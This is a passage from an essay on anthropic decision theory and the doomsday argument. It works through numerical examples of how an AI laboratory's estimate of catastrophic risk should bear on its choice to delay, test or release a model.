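The last figure is a mistake if she wants the most money in total. She has counted the second waking twice, first to raise the probability of tails and then to double the profit. At 80p she would lose 20p on average each time the experiment ran. A laboratory would make the same error if it raised its estimate of a danger because many laboratories are in its position, and then multiplied the harm by the number of laboratories.

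Some observers, such as people whom a machine creates after a coin toss, have no earlier self who could have made a plan. Armstrong argues that if their choices, odds and consequences are the same as Beauty's, they should decide as she does. He extends this "anthropic decision theory" to people who are not identical through "self-confirming linkings", which are limits on the combinations of decisions people might make that become true if everyone involved believes in them. An agent who follows the theory treats its decision as linked to those of anyone who would do the same, and then uses the ordinary probabilities.

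On this approach, a selfish presumptuous philosopher bets at even odds, because he doesn't value winnings that go to his counterparts. A philosopher who wants to maximise everyone's total welfare accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, but only because a winning bet in the larger universe pays off that many more times.

Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving a danger, and will number 200 trillion people in total if it does and 200 billion if it doesn't. Armstrong compares a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives with one that pays £1 on an unrelated event that is equally likely. Someone who cares about average welfare finds the second coupon about 500 times as valuable, because £1 raises the average much more in a small population. *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* says this person acts like someone who cares about total welfare and thinks doom more likely,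 even though this person doesn't think doom more likely.

*Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* treats the Great Filter in the same way, using a choice between spending money to help people now and saving it for twenty years. Suppose 10 civilisations reach our stage if the filter is early, and all survive those twenty years. If it is late, 10,000 reach our stage and 90% die out before the money is spent. The two cases are equally likely, and every civilisation follows the same policy. Spending now helps 5,005 civilisations on average, and saving helps 505. Someone who cares about total welfare should therefore save only if the money would do about ten times as much good later. The threshold would be only 1.8 times as much if the decision were based on one civilisation's average chance of survival, which is 55%.

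Critics object that this answers a different question. A commenter on *Anthropic paradoxes transposed into Anthropic Decision Theory* distinguishes believing that doom is near from having a reason to bet on it, and says that the original argument concerned belief. Another thinks that questions about evidence shouldn't depend on morality. A commenter in *Papers framing anthropic questions as decision problems* complains that the theory counts utilities without calculating an ordinary expected utility. Armstrong replies to such objections that an anthropic probability has no definite meaning until one decides how to count the errors of several copies. His approach can help a laboratory that has to choose a policy and knows what it values, but not a regulator who has asked the laboratory to publish a probability of catastrophe.

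### Whether a developer should act differently

Suppose a laboratory can delay a model for a year to make it safer, but 10 million people would die because the model's medical uses would arrive later. There is a 5% chance that something unrelated to the model will soon end humanity whatever the laboratory does, in which case 200 billion people will ever have lived. Otherwise the total will be 200 trillion, unless the model causes extinction. The delay lowers the chance of the model doing so by one percentage point. The doomsday argument's reasoning lowers the chance that humanity has a long future to protect from 95% to 1.9%.

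| Whose lives count | Lives the delay saves if a long future has a 95% chance | Lives it saves if the chance is 1.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might ever live | 1.9 trillion | 37 billion |
| The 8 billion people alive now | 76 million | 1.5 million |

A laboratory that counts everyone should delay even if it accepts the doomsday argument, because so many lives depend on the small remaining chance of a long future. A laboratory that counts only people alive now should delay if it rejects the argument and go ahead if it accepts it. The policy approach supports delay for this laboratory too. Exactly one laboratory is in its position whether the future is short or long, so a plan for that position uses the original 95%.

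A higher probability of doom weakens the case for delay here only because delay can't prevent the unrelated disaster. It would strengthen the case if the extra danger came from the laboratory's own model and delay reduced that danger.

A developer might also decide differently, without using any anthropic probability, if it considers what policy everyone in its position should follow. Ten laboratories might each accept an independent 5% risk of catastrophe for the benefits of a new system. But if the first success provides most of those benefits, letting all ten go ahead creates a total risk of about 40% for little extra gain. Real laboratories are not copies of one another, though, so a laboratory that holds back can't assume that the other nine will too.

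The estimate could often change a great deal without changing the best action. Suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units. Testing a model costs 2 units and prevents half of the catastrophes the model would cause, while a long delay costs 12 units and prevents 90% of them. The table gives the total expected cost of each option for the 10% estimate and two of the averaged estimates.

| Estimated risk | Proceed | Test, then proceed | Delay |
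|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 18% | 18 | 11 | 13.8 |
| 55% | 55 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

Testing is the best option for any risk between 4% and 25%, so it doesn't matter whether the laboratory uses 10% or 18%. Only the 55% figure, which comes from averaging the multipliers, would change its choice. If the laboratory counted future generations and put the loss from a catastrophe at 10,000 units, delay would be the best option for any risk above 0.25%. It would then delay at 10%, and an anthropic argument that raised the estimate to 18% or 55% would not change its decision.
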